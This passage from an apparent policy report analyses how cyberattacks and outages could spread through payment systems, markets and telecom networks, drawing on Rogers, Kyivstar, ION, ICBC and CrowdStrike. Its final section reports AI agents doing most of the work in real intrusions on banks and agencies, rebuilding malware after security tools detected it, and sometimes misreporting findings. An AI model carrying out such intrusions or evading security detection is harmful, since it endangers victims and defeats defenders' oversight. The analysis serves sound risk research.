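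The model also omits effects that could make the damage worse. It follows cash through one payment system and leaves out what happens if frightened lenders withdraw their funding or if the attacked bank's records are wrong. The data don't show what the payments were for, so a missed payment between two trading desks looks the same as a missed payroll of the same amount.

### A real attack on a supplier

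The most important assumption is that the attacked bank can send no payments. A real attack gives some idea of how realistic this is. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) used confidential Federal Reserve data to study an attack on a company through which a group of US banks sent their Fedwire payments. They don't name the company or give the date of the attack, and they say only that it lasted several days. The company found the intruder and took its own systems offline, which cut off its customers.

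The researchers compared these customers with banks that did not use the company. On the first and worst day, the customers sent 33% fewer payments than the others, worth 46% less. They could still send the rest because Fedwire accepts payments by other routes, which are slower and involve more manual work. Switching to these routes was difficult because staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove who they were. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and on the first day the customers used the extra hours to send large payments, which raised the value they sent by 6%.

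The shortage still reached banks that had no connection with the company. The more a bank normally relied on payments from the company's customers, the more its income fell. To make up the difference, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the largest used their own reserves. These banks mostly avoided passing the shortage on by making payments late into the evening, so the chain described in the three-bank example mostly stopped at the second step.

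The attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments on the first day. Without the backup routes, it would have disrupted 0.7%. Both figures are far smaller than the New York Fed's estimate, mainly because the customers sent only a small share of the country's payments, even though they were fairly large banks on average. The largest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly.

The case gives good reason to think that a bank could still make some of its payments on a day when only its usual connection failed. It is less reassuring about an attack inside a bank, because these customers still had accurate records and their staff knew what to type into the backup system. It also can't show whether manual work would be enough for a bank that sends hundreds of billions of dollars a day.

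Eisenbach and colleagues modelled the failure of a more important supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks. If all of its customers stopped sending payments, impaired banks would hold an average of 60% of assets, well above the figure for any single bank. An attacker would only have to break into one company.

### Two crashes that lasted minutes

Damage can also spread from one firm to another through prices, which move faster than payments. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., when traders were already nervous. By then, buy orders for a large fund that tracks the same index had shrunk to a quarter of their level that morning, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

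At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Many individual shares went through a separate crisis, and some briefly traded for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange was publishing quotes for 1,665 securities at least 5 seconds late, so some traders were reacting to outdated prices. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that US shares lost $862 billion in value in 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

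The Flash Crash is useful evidence even though no attack caused it, because an intruder who controlled a large firm's orders could cause a similar burst of selling. A five-second trading pause was enough to stop the fall that day because no bad news had caused it, and buyers who looked again saw a bargain. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* says an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event.

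At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion within three minutes, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Associated Press (2013) reported that day that it had issued a denial at 1:12 p.m. Prices returned to their original level within seven minutes of the correction, according to MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013).

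The hackers had broken into a social media account, not an exchange. Their lie was short-lived partly because it was easy to check. The White House could say that the president was fine, and the message had never appeared on the agency's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted. A false report that a particular bank could not pay its debts would be much harder to disprove in five minutes, particularly if the bank's systems were down. Even a true denial might not persuade people, since a bank in trouble would say the same thing.

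Investors who sold in those minutes permanently lost money, but neither fall damaged trading and settlement systems. The following incidents affected those systems and lasted longer.

### ION, ICBC and CrowdStrike

ION sells software that brokers use to process derivatives trades after making them. At the end of January 2023, criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Banks and brokers in Europe and the United States had to process trades by hand. Kotidis and Schreft note that one of these firms, StoneX, could not run its checks on requests for payments and transfers, which delayed its clearing work. ION began to reconnect customers after about a week. For roughly three weeks, the US derivatives regulator could not publish its weekly report on traders' positions because brokers could not send it reliable figures.

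The damage stayed limited mainly because the exchanges and clearing houses kept running. Brokers could still trade, but they struggled to keep track of their trades. That is tolerable for a few days in a calm market. In a falling market, a broker that does not know its customers' positions cannot tell which of them owe it more collateral, and it must still pay the clearing house on time.

In November 2023 ransomware hit the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The attack cut the firm off from the systems it used to settle trades in US government bonds for other investors. Staff sent settlement details to other firms on a USB stick carried by messenger, according to Bloomberg. Reuters reported that the unsettled trades left the firm temporarily owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, which handles settlement for much of this market, and that ICBC put in capital to cover the debt.

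The firm said it had cleared the trades from the day of the attack and the next day's financing deals, so the worst of the emergency passed within about two days, although other firms were slower to reconnect to it. Customers sent their trades through rivals, and the bond market as a whole kept working. The outcome depended heavily on the parent company's money. A broker of the same size without a rich owner might have failed because the computer outage kept it from paying a debt it otherwise had the means to pay.

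On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage by sending out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, so some organisations took days to recover. Estimates of the cost to the 500 largest US companies alone exceed $5 billion, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, notes that the outage is regarded as the largest operational incident in history.

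The faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted finance less than it disrupted airlines and hospitals. Some bank staff could not log in, and the London Stock Exchange's company news service went down for part of the day, but share trading continued. Many exchanges run their matching engines on Linux, which the update did not affect. The fault also left data intact and had an obvious cause, which CrowdStrike announced within hours. An attacker who controlled a similar update could have destroyed data and would have had no reason to help victims recover.

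In these three cases the harm lasted days or weeks, compared with minutes for the two crashes. People worked around the broken part by using other brokers, other software or paper, which was possible because most other firms were still working.

### The European Board's scenarios

In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board described three scenarios for how attacks using advanced AI might develop. It did not estimate how likely they were, and said they were neither predictions nor a complete list.

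In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use AI to attack smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency businesses, stealing assets or demanding ransom. Most of the banks lose little, and the authorities have to wind up only one, but some crypto firms go bankrupt. Customers of small banks then begin moving their deposits to big ones, rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks, and those banks have to pay more to borrow. No single attack threatens the whole financial system, but the harm builds up over months as customers conclude that small institutions are unsafe.

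In another scenario, foreign intelligence services use AI to spy. Within three months they have hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. Payments and trading continue normally, and banks dismiss the odd signs they notice as system noise. Over the years, the stolen information helps foreign rivals win contracts and anticipate policy, and EU banks lose market share without knowing why.

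The most severe scenario is sabotage by a state, which uses an AI model to gain footholds in payment, clearing and settlement systems while Western intelligence wrongly expects it to attack defence, energy and water. When the state fears it can no longer hide the model, it attacks several of these financial systems at once and floods the public with false information. It also leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Backup arrangements are inadequate, and the damage to the EU's financial sector is immediate and long-lasting.

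The criminal scenario is the closest to past events, including the AI-assisted payment fraud at Indian banks. It adds a slow movement of deposits, for which the Board offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of size. Espionage would be the hardest to rule out, since successful spying would look the same as no attack. The sabotage scenario requires several unlikely successes, because the attacker must get into a number of separate, well-defended systems and stay hidden in all of them until the same day. No public test has shown an agent doing that, and GPT-6 Astra did not get into any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests.

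The Board's scenarios share an assumption that is already out of date, that European defenders would have nothing comparable to the attackers' tools. The Board finished gathering its information on 1 June 2026, when EU institutions had lost their access to Anthropic's newest models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so a bank in Frankfurt can now run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and so can criminals like those in the Board's first scenario.

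### More attacks, faster and at the same time

The IMF note by Adrian and colleagues argues that AI is dangerous mainly because it helps criminals with attacks they already carry out, such as stealing passwords, exploiting old software and locking up files. AI lets them find flaws faster, attack more often and reach more targets. Because banks share so much software, one new flaw could let attackers into many of them within the same few hours.

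A simple calculation shows why the timing of outages matters. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of being out of action on any given day. If their failures are independent, three or more will be down together on about one day in 8,800, or once in 35 years of trading. If every failure instead comes from a flaw in software that all ten use, all ten will be down together on one day in a hundred. Each bank still fails as often as before, so a bank that looked only at its own record would notice no difference.

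In the New York Fed's model, the simultaneous loss of payments from a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets would have pushed one of the five largest banks below its threshold on 23 of the 250 working days in 2018. The group contained 24 banks on average. Breaking into that many banks at once used to take a large team. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 24 attempts would cost about $4,000. The attacker would still have to know which banks to choose and on which day, and each bank would have to be as easy to enter as an unmonitored test network.

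There is some evidence that attacks are getting faster. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike figures showing that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others in 2025, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, and its figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. According to the IMF note, AI is also less effective against software built for a single institution, which limits simultaneous attacks. Many of the oldest banking systems use such software, though they are also among the hardest to repair.

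Eisenbach and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no cyberattack had yet had truly systemic consequences for the US financial system. The European Board agrees that most past incidents affected single institutions, but it attributes this partly to conditions that may not last. Successful attacks were rare and seldom overlapped, and coordinated ones took a lot of time and money. If that is right, the lack of systemic damage so far reflects attackers' limited resources more than the financial system's resilience.

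That reading of these cases seems too pessimistic. The attacks on ION, ICBC and the unnamed payments supplier all succeeded, but they did not cause a crisis because other firms had spare cash, other routes and staff who could do the work by hand. Cheaper attacks do not remove these safeguards, but they strain some more than others. The Federal Reserve can lend to many banks on the same evening if it can still reach them and knows what they are owed. Manual work is harder to expand, because each bank has a limited number of people authorized to send payments, and firms that share a supplier would all be calling the same engineers.

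## What could a cyberattack do to communication networks, and how would it reach the markets?

An attack on a telecom operator's core network, or on the network management system that controls it, can cut off millions of people within minutes, whereas an attack on a single mast or cable cuts off a neighbourhood. An accident cut off Rogers customers in Canada in 2022, and hackers cut off Kyivstar customers in Ukraine in 2023. The Canadian failure disrupted ordinary payments far more than the stock market, because it took down the country's debit card network while the Toronto Stock Exchange kept trading.

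### Why one fault can silence a whole operator

Network operators prepare for broken parts by laying cables along more than one route and running spare routers beside the main ones. This works well when a digger cuts a cable or a power supply burns out. Spares help much less against a wrong instruction, because an engineer or an intruder using the management system can send it to the spare too. The machines also tend to be of the same few types and run the same software, so hundreds of them usually share any flaw found in one.

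Many operators send mobile calls, home broadband and business lines through one shared core because it costs less than two. In *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the consultancy Xona Partners considered this a normal design choice among large operators. If the shared core fails, customers may lose mobile service and home internet at the same time.

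Operators also depend on one another. Small ones rent capacity from large ones, and some of the companies that lost service in the Rogers failure used its wireless network to run their own. An outage at one operator can also disrupt another when customers try to switch. On the day of the Kyivstar attack, so many Kyivstar subscribers tried to move to Vodafone Ukraine that its app and account top-up system began to fail, according to NV's *Vodafone Ukraine struggles with app, payment failures after Kyivstar outage* (2023).

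### Rogers: from a deleted filter to a dead card terminal

On Friday 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecom company Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. At 4:43 a.m. its staff deleted a routing filter. Routers exchange lists of addresses, and the filter had limited how many addresses some routers passed to the core. Core equipment began failing within two minutes. By 4:58 the addresses had exceeded the core routers' memory, and more than 12 million customers had lost their mobile, landline or internet service. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated that Canada had lost a quarter of its observable internet connectivity (Euronews, 2022).

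Rogers could have prevented the crash by limiting how much routing information its core routers would accept. The company first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating as each phase succeeded. By the sixth phase, the deletion was rated low risk, so nobody had to test it in a laboratory or get senior approval. The earlier phases had made different changes, so their success was poor evidence that the deletion was safe.

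Repair was slow mainly because Rogers ran its management network over the core that had just failed. Engineers could not log in to the broken routers remotely, and the control centre had no backup line from another company. Staff took more than two hours to reach the control centre in person. Most of them also had Rogers phones, so nearly five hours after the failure, the company was sending SIM cards from rival operators to its remote sites to let technicians talk to the people directing the repair.

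Without the routers' error logs, the engineers had to guess which of several changes made that night had caused the outage, and their first guess was wrong. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. They then reconnected phones gradually, because millions registering at once could have overloaded the network again. Service was largely back by 7:00 on Saturday morning, 26 hours after the deletion.

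At 6:00 on the first morning, Rogers' chief technology officer contacted his counterparts at Bell and TELUS to tell them of the outage and warn them about possible cyberattacks. An hour into the failure, the company apparently could not rule out an attack, and a regulator or an exchange would have known even less.

Emergency calls failed because Rogers' masts kept transmitting while its core was down. A phone that finds no signal from its own operator will normally use any other network to reach 9-1-1, but many phones stayed connected to Rogers' masts and tried to call through the failed core. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones switched to another network by themselves. Removing the SIM card could also have helped, but Rogers did not tell its customers this. It notified the companies that run the 9-1-1 network at 8:39, almost four hours after the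 failure began. The public version of Xona's review omits how many emergency calls failed.

The failure reached shops through Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network and the e-Transfer service for sending money between bank accounts. When a shopper taps a debit card, the terminal sends a request through the shop's internet connection, Interac's network passes it to the shopper's bank, and the bank's approval comes back the same way. Shops with a Rogers connection could not send the request. Shops that used other operators had working connections but still could not take debit cards, because the link between Interac and the banks had failed.

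Each of Interac's services had redundant networks with separate circuits, but all the circuits proved vulnerable to the fault in Rogers' core (Interac, 2023). Interac was then handling nearly 25 million transactions on a similar day. Its e-Transfer service was down from 4:45 on Friday morning to 5:24 on Saturday, according to the incident log in *Alert!* from Central 1, a company that provides payment services to credit unions. Credit cards still worked, IT World Canada reported. Access Credit Union's *Nationwide Rogers network outage impacting banking services* said that Rogers customers could not receive the login codes their banks text to them, so some were locked out of online banking even though their banks' own computers were working.

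Separate circuits gave so little protection because they depended on the same company. Suppose each of two circuits breaks for 10 hours a year for local reasons. If the breaks are independent, both circuits will be down together for about 41 seconds a year. If the company behind both circuits also fails completely for 24 hours once in ten years, that adds an average of 2.4 hours a year, about 200 times as much. Connecting through a second company with the same record would reduce the 2.4 hours to a few seconds.

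Interac finished adding a second carrier and a third link in June 2023. These additions protect it very well against another accident like the one at Rogers. They may protect it less against an attack, because two carriers often buy the same equipment, and an intruder with an exploit for that equipment could disrupt both on the same day.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, set limits on its core routers and given its response teams phones on other networks. It also decided to split its core in two, one for mobile and one for fixed lines. In a letter of July 2026, listed in the CRTC's *General Information* file on the outage, the company said that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations. (The CRTC is the Canadian regulator.)

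### Spying leaves the phones working

Spies who break into a telephone network usually want it to keep running so that they can collect calls and records. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Charter, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. T-Mobile largely escaped because it caught the intruders early. After months of searching, its head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, in 2024 and cut the cable to the system the hackers were using.

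Recovery time from an operation like Salt Typhoon is hard to estimate, because a network operator can't easily prove that every intruder has gone. Early warning didn't prevent the hack. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government heard in 2022 that weaknesses in the country's networks had created a "perilous" situation. The government's own cyber agency gave this warning in a report that officials withheld from the public, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

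Some foreign access was also visible. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a congressional investigation into three Chinese state-owned carriers that still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States. One carrier's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence that the carrier helped Salt Typhoon, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

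### Kyivstar and Viasat

Hackers with enough access to spy on a network can also destroy it. Hackers were inside Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, from at least May 2023 and probably had full access by November. That access would have let them steal personal data, locate phones and read text messages. At about 5 a.m. on 12 December, they began wiping the company's computers, and about 24 million users lost service. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, described the attack in a Reuters interview republished by Insurance Journal (2024) and said he was "pretty sure" that Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, was responsible.

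Vitiuk said the attack had wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs. A presentation from Ukraine's central bank, Dadashova's *Tail risks for payment systems and implications for financial stability* (2024), put the loss at 40% of the company's virtual infrastructure. Both accounts could be right if that 40% included the core, without which customers could make little use of the rest.

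Kyivstar recovered faster than the destruction might suggest. Two days later, more than 90% of its base stations were working and voice calls were back across the country, according to its parent company VEON (2023). Mobile data took longer, and Kyivstar declared all services restored on 20 December. In the meantime, many people bought SIM cards from its competitors, but about 1.1 million Ukrainians live in places that no other operator serves. Air-raid sirens did not work properly in some regions. VEON estimated in *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack* that compensating customers would cost about $95 million in revenue.

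The attackers gave up a valuable source of intelligence and did not combine the outage with a major missile strike, which would have made it far more dangerous. Vitiuk did not know why they chose that day, but suggested that an officer may have wanted a promotion.

The attack on Viasat affected far fewer people, but the company's customers waited longer for repairs. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker got into the management network for KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe, and used it to send ordinary management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote part of each modem's memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reported several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

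The network was stable again within days, and the satellite was never in danger. But Viasat couldn't remotely repair modems it couldn't reach, and by 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The damage was limited to one section of the network, and government customers that Viasat served directly kept their connections. However, Ukrainian military and government bodies were among the users who lost modems, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

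The Viasat attacker and the Rogers engineers did much the same thing technically. Both used a legitimate management tool to send a valid instruction with disastrous effects. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs and may not flag such an instruction, so operators have to limit who can send one and how many machines it can reach at a time.

### What the industry expects from AI attackers

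None of the published accounts of these attacks mentions an AI agent, but they do show what an agent might speed up. The Kyivstar intruders spent at least seven months inside the network, and Vitiuk thought expert guidance would have helped them find their way around such a large system. Current agents are good at reading documentation and mapping unfamiliar systems, though no one has publicly tested them on a telephone operator's core network.

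In its briefing to chief executives, GSMA expects AI to find a year's worth of vulnerabilities in as little as four weeks. It is particularly concerned about minor flaws, which operators have been able to leave for later, because the new models can combine several into a serious attack and there are many more minor flaws than critical ones. Operators also have to wait for manufacturers to write most of the patches. Regulators demand faster patches but also penalise the outages that hurried patches can cause.

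The briefing is a warning from GSMA, a trade association that wanted access to Mythos for its members and their suppliers, and it cites no AI attack on a mobile network. GSMA proposes to set up a group of operators to share tested findings. It also advises operators to isolate vulnerable systems they cannot patch and to ask their suppliers which models they can access.

Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Attwood (2026) of the consultancy Analysys Mason gave a calmer assessment in *Telecoms operators and vendors should prepare for the impact*. He thought the claims about Mythos were "somewhat exaggerated". He argued that the model roughly followed the existing rate of improvement and that other models, some much smaller, could find the flaws Anthropic had made public. He agreed with GSMA that operators would have to install many more patches, but thought it was unclear whether attackers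 or defenders would gain more.

His argument about the rate of improvement no longer holds, because Mythos Preview beat the AI Security Institute's earlier trend. His practical point has held up better. Anthropic's method of searching for flaws needs source code, which operators don't have for most equipment they buy. They can check the programs they write and the open-source software they use, but they depend on manufacturers for the rest. Attackers without the source code face the same obstacle, unless they steal it or learn enough by experimenting on the equipment.

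In the spring of 2026, India's communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, called an unscheduled meeting with telecoms companies and academics, and asked the companies to bring a plan of action to the next one. Telecom Live's *AI models raise telecom cyber threat concerns in India* relayed this from the Economic Times, which relied on unnamed sources. The technology chief of Bharti Airtel, one of the largest operators, said the company was asking suppliers what needed fixing, according to Telecom Live's *Telcos step up vendor checks as Anthropic's 'Mythos' flags new cyber risks*.

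By November officials had held three or four such meetings. An unnamed senior official told Business Standard that the operators' systems were "pretty robust" and that the government had not noticed an incident at any of them (*Telecom ministry, carriers working on preventing AI-led cyber attacks*, 2026). This probably rules out a large outage, which the whole country would have seen. It is much weaker evidence against spying, given how long the intruders stayed hidden at Kyivstar. The government also has a financial reason for concern, because the same networks carry the phone payments Indians make through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI).

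### What markets need from networks

Trading, clearing and settlement all assume that messages arrive. The backups differ according to what the message is for.

| What has to get through | If it stops | Usual backup |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Traders act on old prices or stop trading | A second feed from another data centre |
| Orders | Brokers can't buy, sell or cancel | Private lines from two carriers, or another broker |
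| Payment messages | Banks run short of incoming money | A second carrier, or a slower manual route |
| Calls between staff | Nobody can approve emergency measures | Phones on another network, or satellite phones |

Exchanges are fairly well protected from failures of the public internet, because many professional trading firms keep their computers in the same building as the matching engine or connect to it by private line. On the day of the Rogers outage, one price feed failed at a Toronto data centre of TMX Group, which owns the Toronto Stock Exchange. In a notice titled *Technical Issue Impacting TMX IP Data via TCF Site* (2022), TMX Group said a carrier outage was a possible cause, without naming the carrier, and told clients to take the feed from a second site in Markham. Trading continued, and Rogers' shares closed 73 cents lower.

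Switching to a backup can interrupt the market. On 1 November 2022, a technical fault at the Toronto exchange led TMX to stop trading and restart from its backup site. Trading resumed at 11:20 a.m., according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trading resumes for the TSX, TSXV and Alpha markets after technical issue* (2022). A similar halt would do more harm if prices were falling, because many investors who wanted to sell would be unable to.

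Small investors have less protection, because most of them trade through an app on a phone. If a large operator failed, the exchange would stay open with some of its usual buyers and sellers missing. A large sale can move prices further when there are fewer orders to absorb it, as happened in the flash crash of 2010. But professional firms do most of the trading, and the Rogers outage caused no reported disorder in share prices.

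The Kyivstar attack tested banks more severely. Dadashova reported that head offices stayed in contact with their branches through backup channels, and that the attack mainly affected card terminals and cash machines that used Kyivstar SIM cards. Accounts differ on mobile banking. Two days after the attack, the central bank said there were no problems because most apps did not use text messages to confirm a customer's identity, according to NV's *Are ATMs and POS terminals working after the Kyivstar cyberattack?* (2023). Six months later, Dadashova said that Kyivstar customers had struggled to complete payments because they could not confirm their identity. The later account is probably more complete, since the central bank had good reason to keep people calm during the crisis.

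The central bank's deputy governor urged banks to consider backup channels during the outage, as UNN's *NBU advises banks to create backup communication channels amid cyberattack on Kyivstar* reported. The central bank later began drafting rules on the risks of banks relying on outside companies such as Kyivstar.

### If both failed together

The closest thing to a joint attack also happened in Ukraine that week. While Kyivstar was down, someone flooded the Ukrainian bank Monobank with junk traffic, a common way to knock a website or app offline. Ukrinform's *UK intel* reports a British Ministry of Defence intelligence update that mentions both events. Only one bank was involved, and cashless payments continued as usual in most of the country, so the episode gives little idea of what would happen if attackers disabled several large banks or a clearing house while the phones were out.

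Financial firms have relied on communication to recover from past cyberattacks. During the attacks on the payments supplier and on ICBC's New York brokerage, staff had to contact the Federal Reserve or other firms to arrange slower ways of working. Rogers had trouble assembling its repair team without phones, and a bank whose staff all used an operator that failed would have the same trouble.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a network outage would worsen a financial crisis. The New York Fed's model assumes that the banks not under attack can still communicate and pay normally, and the Rogers and Kyivstar outages happened while the banks' own records were intact. Exchanges and banks rarely disclose which carriers they use or where the cables run, so an outsider can't count how many would lose both their main and backup lines to the same fault. Even Interac, which had far better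 information about its own circuits, discovered that it had this weakness only when they failed.

A mobile network outage could slow a bank run, because customers without a signal can't move their deposits on an app, but it could also add to the panic, because they can't read their bank's assurance that their money is safe. Dadashova recommended that regulators and banks prepare for a simultaneous shock to several banks, payment systems and the central bank. Ukraine had already had to rewrite its banks' contingency plans after the invasion, because few of the plans had allowed for a full-scale war.

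## Who might misuse such agents, and what have they done so far?

Criminals, intelligence services and lone attackers have all used language-model agents to break into real organisations, including banks. In nearly all documented cases, they wanted money or information. Most had no reason to stop a market or a telephone network, and stopping one would usually leave thieves worse off.

### Criminal groups

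A gang that steals from a bank needs the payment system to keep working until the money is out of reach. The money has to arrive in an account the gang controls, and usually pass through several more, before anyone can turn it into cash. If payments stop, the gang can't move the money, and the bank's engineers start reading the logs.

In the attacks in India in the autumn of 2026, the attackers changed business records or approval rules, and the firms' normal payment processes then sent the money without raising an alert, according to the CERT-In advisory that The Hacker News reported. The targets included digital lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). India's cybercrime centre warned that criminals were also using agents to erase the evidence, according to Ranjan's *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks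 and machine-speed fraud* (2026). The centre described the unauthorised transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is ten million rupees, roughly $110,000, so the losses could be anything from a few hundred thousand dollars upwards.

Criminal groups used to be short of skilled labour, because few people can find their way around an unfamiliar company's network and those who can may need days for each victim. CERT-In found that agents had cut the time between entry and theft from days to a few hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an attack by suspected members of the data-theft group ShinyHunters. They used agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into one software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

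The largest reported campaign against finance was in Latin America. A group called CyberCartel used agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI to attack more than 400 financial targets, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that the group stole passwords and other details from over 400 institutions. It is safer to say that the group attacked that many, because attackers usually fail against many of the organisations they target.

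Agents have been less help to attackers in making money from their attacks. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Attackers also need accomplices with bank accounts to move stolen funds.

Ransomware gangs aim to disrupt a single victim and then charge it to restore its systems, but they can misjudge how much depends on that victim. The attack on ION, for example, left brokers on two continents processing trades by hand.

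### Betting on a crash

A criminal could also try to profit from the disruption itself, by betting that prices will fall and then attacking the market. The usual way to make this bet is to borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price. If an attack pushed the market down by 2%, a $10 million bet would earn $200,000 before costs. Earning $10 million would take a $500 million bet. Options can produce the same profit with less money up front, but a large purchase in a small options market shortly before an attack would look suspicious.

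Each of these trades leaves a record. The exchange logs the time of the order and the firm that sent it, the broker has the customer's identity documents, and the profit goes into an account. After an attack, investigators can list the people who gained most and ask what they knew beforehand. The list will include many innocent investors who happened to bet on a fall, and a guilty name may belong to a shell company in a country that won't help. Even so, these records give investigators far more to work with than a ransom paid in cryptocurrency.

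Criminals who manipulate prices have hidden behind other people's accounts. CrowdStrike reported that Chinese-speaking attackers took over customers' accounts at Japanese brokers and used them to push up the prices of thinly traded China-based shares. Investigators traced the purchases to the victims, but somebody must have owned the shares earlier and sold them at the higher price. Those sales are also on record, and the scheme needed the market to stay open.

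### States

An intelligence service that wants information, like a thief, benefits from leaving systems running, as Salt Typhoon's long stay in US telephone networks showed. A government that steals for money also benefits, because stolen cryptocurrency is worth little if nobody can trade it. InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike flags AI-driven cyberattacks on global financial firms* (2026) reports that hackers linked to North Korea took $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025.

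A state at war may gain more from the disruption than it loses. Sanctions may already have cut it off from the enemy's banks, and confusion behind the front line has military value. The attackers who wiped Kyivstar's computers made no money from it. But a government that holds the other country's bonds, or sells it a large share of its exports, would suffer some of the damage itself.

States could usually pay for an attack, but they too had a limited number of skilled hackers. Agents ease that shortage but don't make retaliation any less likely. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented state case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used agents to target about 30 organisations at once, including technology companies, financial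 institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It said the victims included technology companies and government agencies, but did not say whether the group got into a bank.

People chose the targets, and a program then divided the work among many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

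That percentage measures only labour. The operators did little of the work, but they decided whether to move from scouting to breaking in, which stolen passwords to use and what data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are probably a smaller obstacle now, since newer models have taken over a hardened test network without help.

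Later state operations have used models from more than one company. The security firm Deepwatch describes attacks on government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, in which suspected Chinese state operators used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands.

In another case, Anthropic found a group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Its agents also checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it. A new detection rule may therefore now stop an intruder for hours instead of weeks.

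The hotel case is closer to an attack on a communication network than most of what Anthropic found. A suspected ShinyHunters member also held about 400,000 customer records from a telecoms or internet company, including bank account details. The attack on the European telecoms provider went further than either of these, because the agent broke into the operator itself.

### Insiders

A bank employee with a grudge or a debt already has a password and knows which records matter. But most employees understand only their own part of the bank, and banks generally require a second person to approve a large payment. An agent could explain the unfamiliar systems to the employee, and a capable one might look for a way around the approval, although the employee's name would still be in the login records.

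Attackers can also use AI to get hired by the organizations they target. CFOtech Asia reports that Famous Chollima, a North Korean group known for getting its members hired for remote jobs under false names, doubled its operations with AI-generated identities. A bank that hires one of the group's members gives an attacker a work laptop and legitimate access, so there is no break-in to detect.

### Lone attackers

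Limited time and knowledge used to restrict what one person could do alone. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, according to Yong. The data related to as many as 195 million people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so that total probably includes duplicates or people who have died.

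The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude Code, whose cheapest subscription costs about $20 a month, carried out an estimated 75% of the activity on the agencies' systems. The AI also turned raw information from hundreds of servers into a usable overview of the networks, work that would normally take a team of analysts. The attacker directed the operation throughout and broke into several of the agencies by hand.

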